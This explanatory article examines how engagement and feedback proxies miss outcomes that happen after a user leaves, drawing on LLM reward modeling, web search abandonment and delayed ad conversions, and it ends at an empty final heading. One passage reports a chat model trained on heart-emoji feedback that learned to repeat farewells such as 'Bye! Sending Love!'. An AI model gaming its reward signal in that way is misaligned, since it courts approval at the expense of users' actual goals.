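# When the best outcome ends the session and behavioral reward signals miss it

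## How products learn from behavior, and what they cannot see once the user leaves

Search engines, recommendation feeds, online shops and AI assistants change in response to what their users do. The companies behind them record clicks, ratings, replies and return visits, treat some of these as evidence that a result or an answer was good, and adjust the software to get more of them. This tends to work when the value is in using the product, as when someone plays a song to the end. It works less well when people use a product to get something done elsewhere. Someone who asks an assistant why a program crashes wants the program to be running next month, but the company that makes the assistant has no record of whether it is.

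A session is one continuous stretch of use, which ends when the user leaves or stays inactive for a set period. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) puts that period at 30 minutes for web search, which is still the convention. A behavioral signal is anything a user does inside the product that the company logs and treats as evidence of value. An off-platform outcome is a result of using the product that happens outside it and never enters its logs, such as a job taken or a bug that stays fixed. Because engineers can't see that outcome, they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. The reward signal is the number they then train a learning system to increase.

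### From log to release

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the chat model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. In each round after launch, the team logged conversations, filtered them for privacy and safety, and scored answers with reward models, networks that predict how good an answer is. The team trained the main reward models on annotators' rankings of how engaging answers were, and others on users' behavior. One of the behavioral models estimated p(continue), the probability that the user writes again within ten minutes of an answer. The team then trained the next version on high-scoring answers, tested it on live traffic and released it if it did well.

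Meta tested new models on live traffic with A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions of a product and compare the results. It typically gave the new model and the current one 10% of traffic each for seven days, and measured only engagement, meaning how regularly people used the product and how much the active ones used it. Seven of the eight models released after launch did better than the version they were tested against. The exception was version 12. On prompts from user traffic, a reward model meant to predict engagement scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet activity among engaged users fell by 2.9%.

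Picking the signal is partly guesswork. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, chose the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer because it was easy to interpret and correlated with retention, the share of users who come back within a set period. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. They did not train on retention directly, warning that signals so far removed from any single answer are much harder to model.

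Products could ask people outright instead, but Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that this can be disruptive. They tried to learn from users' follow-up messages, which helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), adding mouse movements and gaze to a reward model raised its accuracy from 55% to 64% in predicting which answer people preferred while reading.

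Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same limit, even though it starts from deliberate judgments. It trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly or prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Engineers first take a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, usually by asking someone which of two answers is better, and use them to fit a reward model that gives each answer a score r. In the standard version, the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so equal scores give a 50% chance and a one-point lead gives 73%. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly, often with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective".

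People who compare two pieces of advice have usually followed neither. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that their rating therefore depends on how they expect the advice to turn out, and that the answer can bias that expectation. An optimistic answer gets a good rating whether or not the purchase it recommends is a good one.

### A thousand people with one problem each

Suppose a company tests two versions of an assistant on a thousand people each, and every person brings one problem. Version A solves 800 of the problems in a single message, and version B solves 500. Everyone whose problem stays unsolved sends five messages in total and then leaves.

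| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 800 | 500 |
| Messages from people with a solved problem | 800 | 500 |
| Messages from people with an unsolved problem | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| All messages | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Answers that drew another message | 800 (44%) | 2,000 (67%) |

A company that counts more messages as more engagement releases B, even though B helps 300 fewer people. A signal like p(continue), the probability that the user continues the conversation, also favors B, because the answers that fail are the ones people reply to.

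A bug in an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave users very poor results, and Kohavi and colleagues report that queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People searched again because the first search had failed, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were worse. Kohavi and colleagues treated the monthly query count as the product of the number of users, sessions per user, and queries per session. They recommended raising sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people come back. They were wary of queries per session, since a fall can mean that users succeed faster or that more of them give up.

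Sessions per user would have revealed the Bing bug if people had gradually stopped coming back. The metric would not work in the thousand-person test, because each person there has one problem, and only those whose problem is still unsolved have a reason to return.

### Three ways the record goes wrong

If the company drops the message count and tries to record solved problems directly, it can still go wrong in three ways, each of which needs a different fix.

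Censoring means that observation stops before the event of interest has happened, so the data can't show whether it happened later or never. Suppose the company receives a report whenever a fix takes hold. All 500 of B's fixes work the same day, while half of A's 800 take ten days because the user has to order a part. A seven-day test then counts 400 successes for A and 500 for B, so it favors B even though A fixes more problems. In the usual notation, T is the time until the event and C is the time at which the log closes. The log records only the smaller of the two and which one it was. For 400 of A's users, it records that the log closed first, just as it does for the 200 whom A never helped.

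Data are "missing not at random" when the chance of recording an outcome depends on what the outcome was. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) measured this on Yahoo's internet radio service. They had listeners rate ten randomly chosen songs and compared those ratings with the ones the same listeners had chosen to give in ordinary use. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. This was partly because listeners could steer their stations toward music they liked, but 64.85% also said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

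Suppose the assistant in the thousand-person test asks "Did this work?" and gets answers from 5% of the people whose problem was solved and 50% of those still stuck. Version A gets 40 yeses and 100 noes, so its success rate appears to be 29% when it is really 80%. Version B gets 25 yeses and 250 noes, or 9%. A still scores higher, but only because the reply rates are the same for both versions. If B's warmer sign-off gets 30% of its satisfied users to answer, it receives 150 yeses and 250 noes and scores 38%, above A. Training can teach a model to do this without anyone intending it. When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for heart emojis, which users often leave at the end of a conversation, the model began repeating farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

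Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, model feedback as Y = Y* × T. A user copies an answer (Y = 1) only if they liked it (Y* = 1) and were in a situation where they would act on that (T = 1). People paste useful facts into documents, but they rarely copy small talk, however much they enjoyed it. If 80% of users like an answer and 5% of those copy it, 4% of all users copy it. Of the 96% who do nothing, 79% (76 of 96) liked the answer, so a system that treats inaction as dislike is wrong about most of them. The copy rate would also be 4% if 10% of users liked the answer and 40% of those copied it. Wang and colleagues estimate liking and acting together, and they prove that the result is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. They tested the method by simulating missing feedback from datasets of explicit ratings,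 so they could check their results against the true ratings, which a live product doesn't have.

Attribution is the problem of deciding how much of an outcome a given click, recommendation or answer caused. Suppose 800 people solved their problem with version A and 500 with version B, but 300 in each group would have solved it anyway by asking a colleague. Version A then deserves credit for 500 solutions and B for 200. Random assignment gives both groups equally helpful colleagues on average, so the difference of 300 between the versions still holds. But the comparison is reliable only if both groups are counted by the same rule. *Online Controlled Experiments for Personalised e-Commerce Strategies* (2018) describes a test of advertisements that show shoppers products they had looked at but not bought. Shoppers who bought during the same session were dropped from the group that saw the advertisements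 but kept in the control group, and the advertising appeared to lower the purchase rate by 10.8 percentage points.

Training also requires scoring individual answers, which comparing whole versions does not do. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer at the end but not to the clarifying question that came earlier. A model trained on thumbs-up therefore came to favor long answers over questions, even where the question had made the good answer possible. Partly for this reason, they did not use such signals directly in reinforcement learning, and used p(continue) and thumbs-up only to help choose training examples.

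### Why a bigger log does not help

If the seven-day test were run on a million people per version, the count would be 400,000 for A and 500,000 for B. The company would reach the same wrong answer with more confidence. Waiting until day ten would help. More data doesn't solve attribution either, because a longer list of people who solved their problem after using A doesn't show how they would have fared without it.

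*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact formula for the error that missing outcomes cause in a survey average, ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ. Here N is the population, n is the number who answer, σ is the spread of the true values, and ρ is the correlation between a person's value and whether the survey recorded it. In the example with 140 replies from A's thousand users, ρ is −0.52, the square root is 2.48 and σ is 0.4, which gives the error of −51 percentage points. With ten million users and the same reply rates, the error stays the same because n and N grow in proportion and all three terms are unchanged. The conventional margin of error, however, shrinks from about 7.5 points to less than a tenth of a point.

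Bradley and colleagues could apply this to real surveys because official vaccination counts provided a benchmark. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated first-dose uptake among US adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people stayed close to the official figure. They calculated that, for a time, the Facebook survey estimated uptake no more accurately than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have.

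The operators of one of the surveys disputed that reading in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They argue that ρ leaves out non-sampling errors and that no single number captures a survey's fitness for every purpose. For deciding where to send resources, they estimate an effective sample of thousands or tens of thousands a week. That is a fair point about comparing places, but it helps little when a company wants to know how often its assistant solved the problem.

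### What an exit means

All thousand of A's users leave, and so do all of B's. A person may leave because the answer worked, because they have given up, or for an unrelated reason, such as their train arriving. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Microsoft, trained judges reviewed recordings of search sessions and rated 53.2% of the searches without a click as successful. The sample deliberately included many difficult sessions.

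Counting every exit as a failure understates A's success rate by 80 percentage points and B's by 50, so the better version gets the larger penalty. Counting every exit as a success overstates A's rate by 20 points and B's by 50. Both rules hide the difference between the versions. In training, the first rule rewards answers that leave something open, since those keep people writing. The second rewards whatever gets people to stop, including answers so useless that nobody tries again. Customer-service bots that count silence as a solved problem use this second rule. Interruptions are wrongly counted as failures under the first rule and as successes under the second.

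OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states the right goal. The company says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign it worked. It says it also watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Logs can record those return visits, but not whether people left having done what they came for.

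Researchers and companies have tried several ways to learn what happens after the user leaves. In follow-up surveys, they ask people days or weeks later how things turned out. Engineers can also add the true result of an interaction to its record hours, days or months afterwards, which is called a delayed label. With linked records, they join the product's log to someone else's data, such as an employer's hiring records or a shop's sales. When waiting for an outcome would take too long, they use an early measurement, called a surrogate, to predict it. Liang and colleagues propose simulated consequences, in which a language model simulates what would probably happen after the user acts on the advice, and the evaluator sees the result before giving a rating.

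## Web search users who leave satisfied without clicking

A results page can answer a question by itself. Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather can read the forecast at the top and leave without clicking. Search engineers nevertheless long treated queries without clicks as failures, and some worked specifically to reduce their number. They also trained ranking systems on clicks, so pages that people clicked moved up and pages they skipped moved down.

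### Judging a search from the query

Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, challenged this view with data from Google, where all three worked. They defined good abandonment as an abandoned query for which the results page met the user's need, so the user had no reason to click or search again. To estimate how common it was, they randomly sampled abandoned queries from one week of logs in autumn 2008. They counted a query as abandoned only if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours.

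The logs did not show what people had wanted or whether they had found it, so Li and colleagues had to judge both. They first asked whether an ideal results page could have met the most likely need behind each query, regardless of the page Google had shown. A currency conversion passed, but a search for free ringtones failed because the user would want to download one. They counted doubtful cases as passes, so the result was an upper bound on good abandonment.

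| | Phone queries sampled | Answerable on the page | PC queries sampled | Answerable on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400 | 54.8% | 400 | 31.8% |
| China | 1,000 | 49.8% | 1,000 | 23.3% |
| Japan | 400 | 32.3% | 400 | 19.0% |

Li and colleagues then looked at Google's actual results pages for the queries that a results page could have answered. They judged that the page had clearly or possibly answered 70% of these queries on phones and 56% on PCs. It did not answer a search for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport, for example. They suggest that phone users tended to ask for things that fit on a results page because opening websites on a phone was still slow and awkward. In the US, 43% of the answerable phone queries were for a local address or phone number.

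The 24-hour rule excludes everyone who searched again the same day, as many people do when a search fails, so the share of good exits among all searches without a click was probably lower than the table suggests.

The judgments were also guesses about what users wanted. One of Li and colleagues was watching a basketball team called IUPUI and searched for those letters on his phone. He only wanted the name of the university, which the results page gave. They would have classed his query as an attempt to reach the university's website, and so as a bad abandonment. Chuklin and Serdyukov, who worked at the Russian search company Yandex, also noted in *Good Abandonments in Factoid Queries* (2012) that nobody can be sure a user was satisfied just because an assessor marked the exit as good.

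### Asking people why they left

Diriye and colleagues (2012), in *Leaving So Soon?*, asked searchers why they left without clicking. They surveyed people about past searches and also asked for the reason at the moment of abandonment, so that people did not have to rely on memory. Satisfaction was a common reason, but about one in five abandonments were unrelated to satisfaction.

A search engine can't interrupt everyone who leaves to ask why, so Diriye and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the reason from the query, the results, cursor movements, scrolling and the rest of the session. *Context-Aware Web Search Abandonment Prediction* (2014) added, as an input, how an abandoned query related to the ones the same person had abandoned before.

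### Timing what people read

The usual evidence of satisfaction after a click was dwell time, the time a user spends on the page they opened. A common rule counts a search as satisfying if the user stays for at least 30 seconds and does not rephrase the query afterward. The rule is rough because the time a satisfied reader needs depends on the topic and the page's complexity. Dwell time cannot be measured for an abandoned query because the user opened no page.

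In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) found no significant correlation between satisfaction and the total time people spent on the results page. But people who looked longer at the answer boxes tended to be more satisfied, and those who spent longer on the ordinary results tended to be less satisfied, probably because they were still looking for an answer.

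Phones don't record where people look, so Williams and colleagues estimated reading time from what was on the screen. For each scroll position, they multiplied the seconds the page stayed there by the share of the screen that the answer filled, then added up the results. An answer that fills half the screen for eight seconds and a fifth of it for ten gets 4 + 2 = 6 seconds. They gave the classifier these times, the number, length and speed of swipes, and facts about the session such as query length and whether the user rephrased the query.

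Williams and colleagues got their labels from two sources. For the first set, 60 people, most with a computer science background, did five small tasks, such as converting units or finding a celebrity's hair color, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as satisfied. Because each rating covered a whole task, the researchers labeled the last query of a satisfying task as good and every earlier one as bad. For the second set, they paid crowd workers to judge 3,895 abandoned queries from the logs of a digital assistant. The workers saw a screenshot of the results, the previous query and the next one. The first two judges agreed on 73% of the queries.

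The classifier was right about 75% of the abandoned queries in the study and 68% of those that crowd workers judged. Most abandoned queries in both sets were bad, so the old assumption that every abandonment is a failure would have been right 68% of the time in the study and 55% in the crowd-judged set, but it would have missed every satisfied user. The classifier found 78% of the good abandonments in the study, and when it called an abandonment good, it was right 59% of the time.

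Even that improvement comes partly from how Williams and colleagues labeled the queries. The strongest single predictor was whether the user rephrased the query, but they had already labeled a query as bad if another followed it in the same task. Swipes and reading times alone, which do not have this problem, reached 70%.

Williams and colleagues deliberately left out features that the search engine controls, such as whether the page had a weather box. Adding them raised accuracy to 78% and 70%. But if engineers used that classifier's output as a goal, a ranking system could raise its score by putting weather boxes everywhere.

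### How Bing came to count success without a click

Machmouchi, a data science manager at Microsoft, describes how Bing's engineers measured the satisfaction of users who left without clicking in a talk called *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction*. At first, the team treated the presence of certain elements on the results page as a sign that these users had succeeded. This method can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one in the same box. The team then combined offline and online methods, and later switched to a measure that used only live data and relied on the user's behavior across the whole session. If someone reads an answer box and then types the same question in different words, the later query is evidence that the box didn't help.

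Earlier researchers had predicted good abandonment, in which users leave satisfied without clicking, on hand-labeled data. In *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) added the prediction to a success metric for live experiments, using a model trained on which parts of the page were visible on the screen. Suppose that in 1,000 sessions, version A of a search engine produces 600 satisfying clicks and 250 good abandonments, and version B produces 640 and 150. A metric that counts only clicks ranks B higher, but one that counts both ranks A higher, by 850 to 790. In an A/B test with millions of users, they found that including good abandonment made a significant difference to the metric. This makes the correction worth having if the model's predictions are right, but the size of the change doesn't show whether they are.

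Other researchers changed the definition of success. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Machmouchi, Awadallah and colleagues (2017) argued that a yes-or-no measure is too crude for what people get from a search, and proposed measuring utility, or how much fulfillment the search gave them. At Yandex, Arkhipova and Grauer (2014) used a click model in *Evaluating Mobile Web Search Performance by Taking Good Abandonment into Account*. A click model is a statistical description of how people work through a list of results, and in this one a user can become satisfied on the results page itself.

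Hwang and colleagues describe Microsoft's newest version of the Session Success Rate. Models trained on the judges' verdicts on recorded sessions score live traffic. The signs that an abandoned query succeeded are that the user spent time on the results page, did not scroll down at once or scan far into the list, and did not rephrase the query in a way that suggests a struggle. A session's score is the average over its queries, so a session with two failed queries and then a successful one scores 1/3. Hwang and colleagues also tried counting a session as successful if any query succeeded, or if the last one did, but the average matched the judges' verdicts best.

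The models reached a balanced accuracy of 68% on abandoned queries, compared with 45% for an earlier rule. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures correctly identified, so guessing scores 50%. The judges also rated 6.5% of the queries with a click as failures, which a metric based on clicks alone would count as successes. The judges inferred satisfaction from a recording, and nobody asked the searchers.

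### The Bing bug and sessions per user

Bing's managers needed a measure that could decide experiments even when they couldn't judge each search. The bug that worsened Bing's results had also raised queries and revenue per user, which showed them not to use those measures. The company's main long-term goals for Bing included its share of all searches and its revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if these numbers were good guides in a short experiment, Bing should have made its results worse on purpose. They compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

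They argue for sessions per user by elimination. The monthly query count is the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session. Random assignment fixes the number of users in an experiment, and a change in queries per session is ambiguous, which leaves sessions per user. For example, if people normally have ten sessions a month with two queries each, they make 20 queries. A bug that makes them rephrase more often might raise this to 10 × 2.2 = 22, which looks like 10% growth. If they then get fed up and come only eight times, the total is 8 × 2.2 = 17.6, a fall of 12% from the original 20. Sessions per user doesn't change until this second stage, but its fall then correctly reflects the harm.

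Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they used sessions because they had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began. A person who fails to find something before lunch and tries again an hour later has one task but two sessions, so the failure raises the metric. Sessions per user also relies on dissatisfied people having an alternative and switching to it before the experiment ends. As in the example of a thousand people with one problem each, the metric fails completely when success removes the reason to return. Judging chat assistants by return visits has the same problem.

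Even when the measure points the right way, a change in it can be hard to detect. With n users in each version, the margin of error on a percentage difference is about 1.96 × √(2/n) × (σ/μ), where μ is the average number of sessions per user and σ is the standard deviation. With 100,000 users per version and σ equal to μ, the margin is 0.88%. Running the test long enough to double the number of users should reduce it to 0.62% if σ/μ stays the same. But a longer test also brings in people who visit once, while regular users keep adding sessions. If this raises σ/μ to 1.41, the margin goes back to 0.88%. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, running an experiment longer did not narrow the margin at all.

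Much of the appeal of Session Success Rate is its sensitivity. Across about 4,000 experiments at Microsoft, it showed a statistically significant change about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user did. Hwang and colleagues compared the direction of the two measures in 12 experiments where sessions per user had moved significantly. The measures moved in the same direction in seven experiments and in opposite directions in one, and in the other four Session Success Rate did not move significantly. The directions matched most often for changes to ranking and presentation, in six of seven experiments. Because the comparison treats sessions per user as correct, it can't reveal errors that both measures share.

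### What AI summaries did to the click

In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries at the top of many results pages. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, which found that as much as 68% of US Google searches ended without a click to a website by early 2026. That figure covers all searches, including those without a summary, and people were leaving without clicking long before the summaries were introduced.

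In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center analyzed 900 US adults' browsing from March 2025, which included 91,121 visits to Google results pages. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of pages with an AI Overview and 15% of pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the AI Overview on about 1% of the pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an AI Overview and 16% of pages without one.

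In this study, ending a session meant leaving the browser for as little as five seconds, so glancing at a text message would count. Chapekis and colleagues also collected the results pages in April, and some may have differed from what people saw in March. The main difficulty is that summaries appear more often for certain kinds of query, especially questions, and people may finish with those sooner anyway. The differences remained when they controlled for this, but the size of the difference in session endings depended on the query. Their regression implies that a summary was associated with about 61% higher odds of ending the session after a simple keyword search, but only about 18% higher odds after a search that began with a question word.

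Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment with 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer. Participants installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed the AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A second group saw Google as usual. A third group was sent to Google's conversational AI Mode, and many people in it dropped out.

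Summaries appeared for about 42% of queries. On those queries, people who saw the summaries clicked 0.38 unpaid results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid them. Their searches were also 33% more likely to involve no clicks at all. On queries that did not trigger a summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later reported the effects as 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more searches without a click.

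The two groups made about the same number of searches and later rated the quality of their results and the ease of finding things similarly. People who saw summaries should have been less satisfied if the additional exits had mostly been failures, and more satisfied if the summaries had saved them much trouble. Most likely, they got from the summary about what they would otherwise have got from a website. However, a single survey about two weeks of searching could easily miss small differences, and it can't show which exits were good.

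Google had said that the clicks remaining after an AI Overview were of higher quality, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in dwell time on the sites people opened or in how often they left at once. Southern (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* that people who clicked after an AI Overview were also no less likely to return to the search page. Google has also said that it has seen no "dramatic decline" in clicks to other sites, though 9to5Google notes that the company would not share its data.

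### Training a ranking on the clicks that are left

A ranking system that learns from clicks loses them mostly where the summary has answered the question, so they are not missing at random. Agarwal and Sen found that the top three results lost the most. Suppose 100 people search for how long to boil an egg. Fifty click a short page that gives the time in its first line, and 20 click a long guide to cooking eggs. Google then adds a summary with the time, perhaps taken from the short page. Clicks on the short page fall to 10, and clicks on the guide fall to 18. A system that treats clicks as votes would now rank the guide above the short page, although both are as useful as before.

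Comparing versions by clicks goes wrong in the same way. Hwang and colleagues describe a new ranking model at Microsoft that increased clicks. Predicted good abandonment fell and overall success did not change significantly, so the model had mainly shifted success away from the results page. In another test, a click measure got worse while good abandonment improved. In both cases the team investigated further instead of releasing or rejecting the change.

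A search engine could recover the missing click data by hiding the summary for a small random share of searches, as Agarwal and Sen's extension did, and training its ranking on the resulting clicks. Those clicks would show which pages people prefer when they have to open one, but not whether the summary was any good.

Treating every exit after a summary as a success would be worse, because a convincing wrong answer ends a search as well as a correct one. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit of searches about pregnancy and baby care, in which 84% of the results pages had an AI Overview. These summaries gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. If a parent believes a wrong summary and closes the browser, the session would probably still count as a good abandonment.

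## Purchases that arrive days after the advertisement was clicked

Online shops advertise to get sales, which often happen on the shop's own website days after the click. Someone may click an advertisement for running shoes on a news site, look at the shoes, close the page and come back eight days later to buy them. Advertisers call the purchase a conversion. The shop often reports it to the advertising company, whereas a search company never finds out whether a user who left without clicking was satisfied. But the shop's report arrives later than the advertising company needs it.

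Under a common arrangement, the shop pays only when someone buys. The advertising company bids for the space in an auction while the page loads, so it has to predict how likely a sale is. If the shop pays $50 per sale and 10% of clicks lead to one, a click is worth $5. If the company's model predicts 4%, the company values the click at $2 and loses auctions it should have won.

The company trains this model on past clicks. The newest clicks are the most useful because campaigns, prices and seasons change, but their outcomes are also the least complete. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) reports that in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, 30% of purchases came within an hour of the click, but half took more than a day and 13% took more than two weeks. If engineers wait two weeks before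 using a click, the model learns nothing about a campaign that started last week, but if they use clicks immediately, they label many future buyers as non-buyers.

Advertisers see the same effect in their reports. Google's *Find out how long it takes for your customers to convert* says that a sale can appear up to 90 days after the click, depending on the advertiser's settings, so recent results may look worse than older ones.

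### Telling rare purchases from slow ones

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, fitted two models together, one for whether a person who clicked will ever buy and one for how long buyers take. The second comes from survival analysis, which studies the time until an event, such as a death or a machine failure. Its basic quantities are the survival function s(t), the probability that the event has not happened by time t, and the hazard h(t), the rate at which the event happens at time t among cases where it has not yet happened.

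Chapelle assumed that buyers have a constant hazard λ, so a future buyer who is still waiting on the twentieth day is as likely to buy that day as they were on the second. The survival function is e^(−λt), the probability density of buying after exactly t days is λe^(−λt), and the average delay is 1/λ.

Everyone dies eventually, but most people who click never buy. The model therefore needs a second quantity, p, the probability that a click ever leads to a purchase. If a purchase came d days after the click, the person was a buyer (probability p) and took d days (density λe^(−λd)), so the click contributes

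p × λe^(−λd).

If there is still no purchase when the click is a days old, either the person will never buy (probability 1 − p) or they will buy later (probability p × e^(−λa)). The click then contributes

1 − p + pe^(−λa).

The likelihood is the product of these terms over all clicks, and training looks for the values of p and λ that maximize it. In practice, both depend on the user and the advertisement, so the model learns one set of weights for p and another for λ. After training, engineers keep the model for p and discard the delay model.

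Suppose 10% of people who click will buy, after ten days on average, so λ is 0.1 per day. The company looks at 1,000 clicks that are all five days old. By then, 39.3% of the eventual buyers (1 − e^(−0.5)) have bought, so the company sees 39 purchases and a conversion rate of 3.9%. Another 61 people will buy later, and 900 never will.

The company can't tell this from the count of 39 alone, because it would see about the same number if only 4% of people ever bought and they took one day on average. The timing of the purchases would distinguish the two cases. With an average delay of ten days, about 22 of the 39 would come in the first two and a half days, because the rate of purchases would have barely started to fall. With an average delay of one day, about 36 would come in that time.

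One way to fit the model is expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the missing outcomes and updating the estimate of p. Suppose the company has the right delay but guesses that p is 5%. Each of the 961 clicks without a purchase then has a 3.1% chance of still leading to one. That adds 30 expected buyers to the 39 known ones and raises the estimate to 6.9%. The next round gives 8.1%, and the estimate settles at 10% after more rounds. At that point, each of the 961 clicks has a 6.3% chance, which adds up to the 61 buyers still to come. After 30 days without a purchase, the chance would be about 0.6%, so the model counts an old click almost entirely as a non-buyer.

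Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, list this model's assumptions, including that the true purchase probability does not change over time, that nobody undoes a purchase, and that almost no purchases come after a fixed window (30 days in Criteo's data). They also point out that maximizing the likelihood is slow. They instead fit a simple model that treats every click without a purchase so far as if it will never lead to one, then divide its estimate by the share of purchases that should have arrived by now. In the example, dividing 3.9% by 39.3% gives about 10%.

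### Delays without an assumed shape

In Criteo's data, the number of purchases at each delay after the click rises and falls every 24 hours, since people shop more at certain times of day, and the pattern differs between campaigns. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, therefore estimated the shape of the delay distribution from the data. They placed 10 to 30 evenly spaced points along the time axis and put a smooth bump at each one. The model learns the height of each bump from the features of the user and the advertisement, and the sum of the bumps is the hazard, h. The survival function exp(−∫h), with the integral running from the click to the present, replaces e^(−λa) in the likelihood.

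They tested this on six periods of Criteo's data, with 50,000 training clicks in each. They measured log loss, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to what happened, so lower is better. Across all campaigns, a model that ignored the delay scored 0.357, Chapelle's scored 0.345 and theirs scored 0.344. On recent campaigns, the model that ignored the delay scored 0.282, Chapelle's did worse at 0.369 and theirs scored 0.258.

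That result is less damning than it looks because Yoshikawa and Imai counted any purchase made after the test period ended as no purchase, so a model lost points for correctly predicting a late one. The test shows which model best predicted the purchases made before the period ended, not how many people eventually bought.

A flexible curve also can't show what happens after the period the data covers. If a campaign is five days old and many of its customers are waiting for payday in three weeks, its log contains no sign of this. Their purchases can only be predicted by assuming that they will behave like customers of older campaigns.

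### Labeling a click now and correcting it later

Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, studied a version of this problem with shorter delays at Twitter. They wanted to predict whether someone would click a video advertisement, and the click could come a minute, an hour or a day after the advertisement appeared. Twitter trained its models continuously, and delaying updates by even five minutes made them much worse.

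The system labels every advertisement as a failure the moment it appears, which produces "fake negatives". If the person later clicks, the system adds a second copy of the record, labeled as a success. Suppose 1,000 people see an advertisement and 100 eventually click. The model trains on 1,100 records, of which 100, or 9.1%, are successes. In general, a true click rate p appears in the training data as b = p/(1 + p), so engineers can let the model learn b and recover the true rate with p = b/(1 − b). Here that is 0.091/0.909, or 10%.

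Ktena and colleagues also tried correcting the records during training by giving each success a weight of 1 + p and each failure a weight of (1 − p)(1 + p), where p is the model's current prediction. When p is 0.1, the 100 successes count as 110 and the 1,000 failures as 990, so the success rate is again 10%.

They trained on 668 million examples from Twitter. Compared with always predicting the average click rate, ordinary training reduced the error by 7.8%, Chapelle's method by 12.1% and each of their two methods by about 13.5%. In a one-week live test, both of their methods raised revenue per thousand advertising requests by about 55% over ordinary training. But they ignored advertisers' budgets in the test, so the gain could be smaller in normal use, where a campaign stops when its money runs out.

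The correction works when clicks come quickly or traffic has been steady for a long time, but it does little for a new campaign with slow purchases. In the earlier example, the first five days would produce 1,000 failures and 39 successes. Since b is 39/1,039, the formula gives 39/1,000, the same 3.9% as before. It corrects for the duplicate records but not for the 61 purchases still to come.

Yasui and colleagues correct for late purchases with importance weighting, which makes some training examples count more than others so that the data resemble what the company would have if it could see every outcome. In the example, each known purchase gets a weight of 1/0.393, or 2.54, so the 39 known buyers count as 100. Each click without a known purchase gets a weight of 0.937, so these 961 clicks count as 900.

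The method learns the weights by treating the data as if it had ended a week earlier. It compares the purchases the company would have known about on that date with those that arrived during the following week, and trains a model to predict the difference. Purchases that arrived after that week are still missed, so the weights are still somewhat too small when delays are long.

On Criteo's data, Yasui and colleagues' model had a log loss of 0.393, compared with 0.399 for Chapelle's model and 0.408 for one that ignored the delay. It took about 2 hours to train, compared with 140 for Chapelle's. Yasui and colleagues then ran a 14-day A/B test on a campaign at the Japanese advertising service Dynalyst, with about a million advertisements. Purchases rose by 31% and spending by 28%, while the cost per purchase did not change significantly. The old model had been bidding too little, and the new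 one mostly bought more of the same kind of advertising.

### How long to wait

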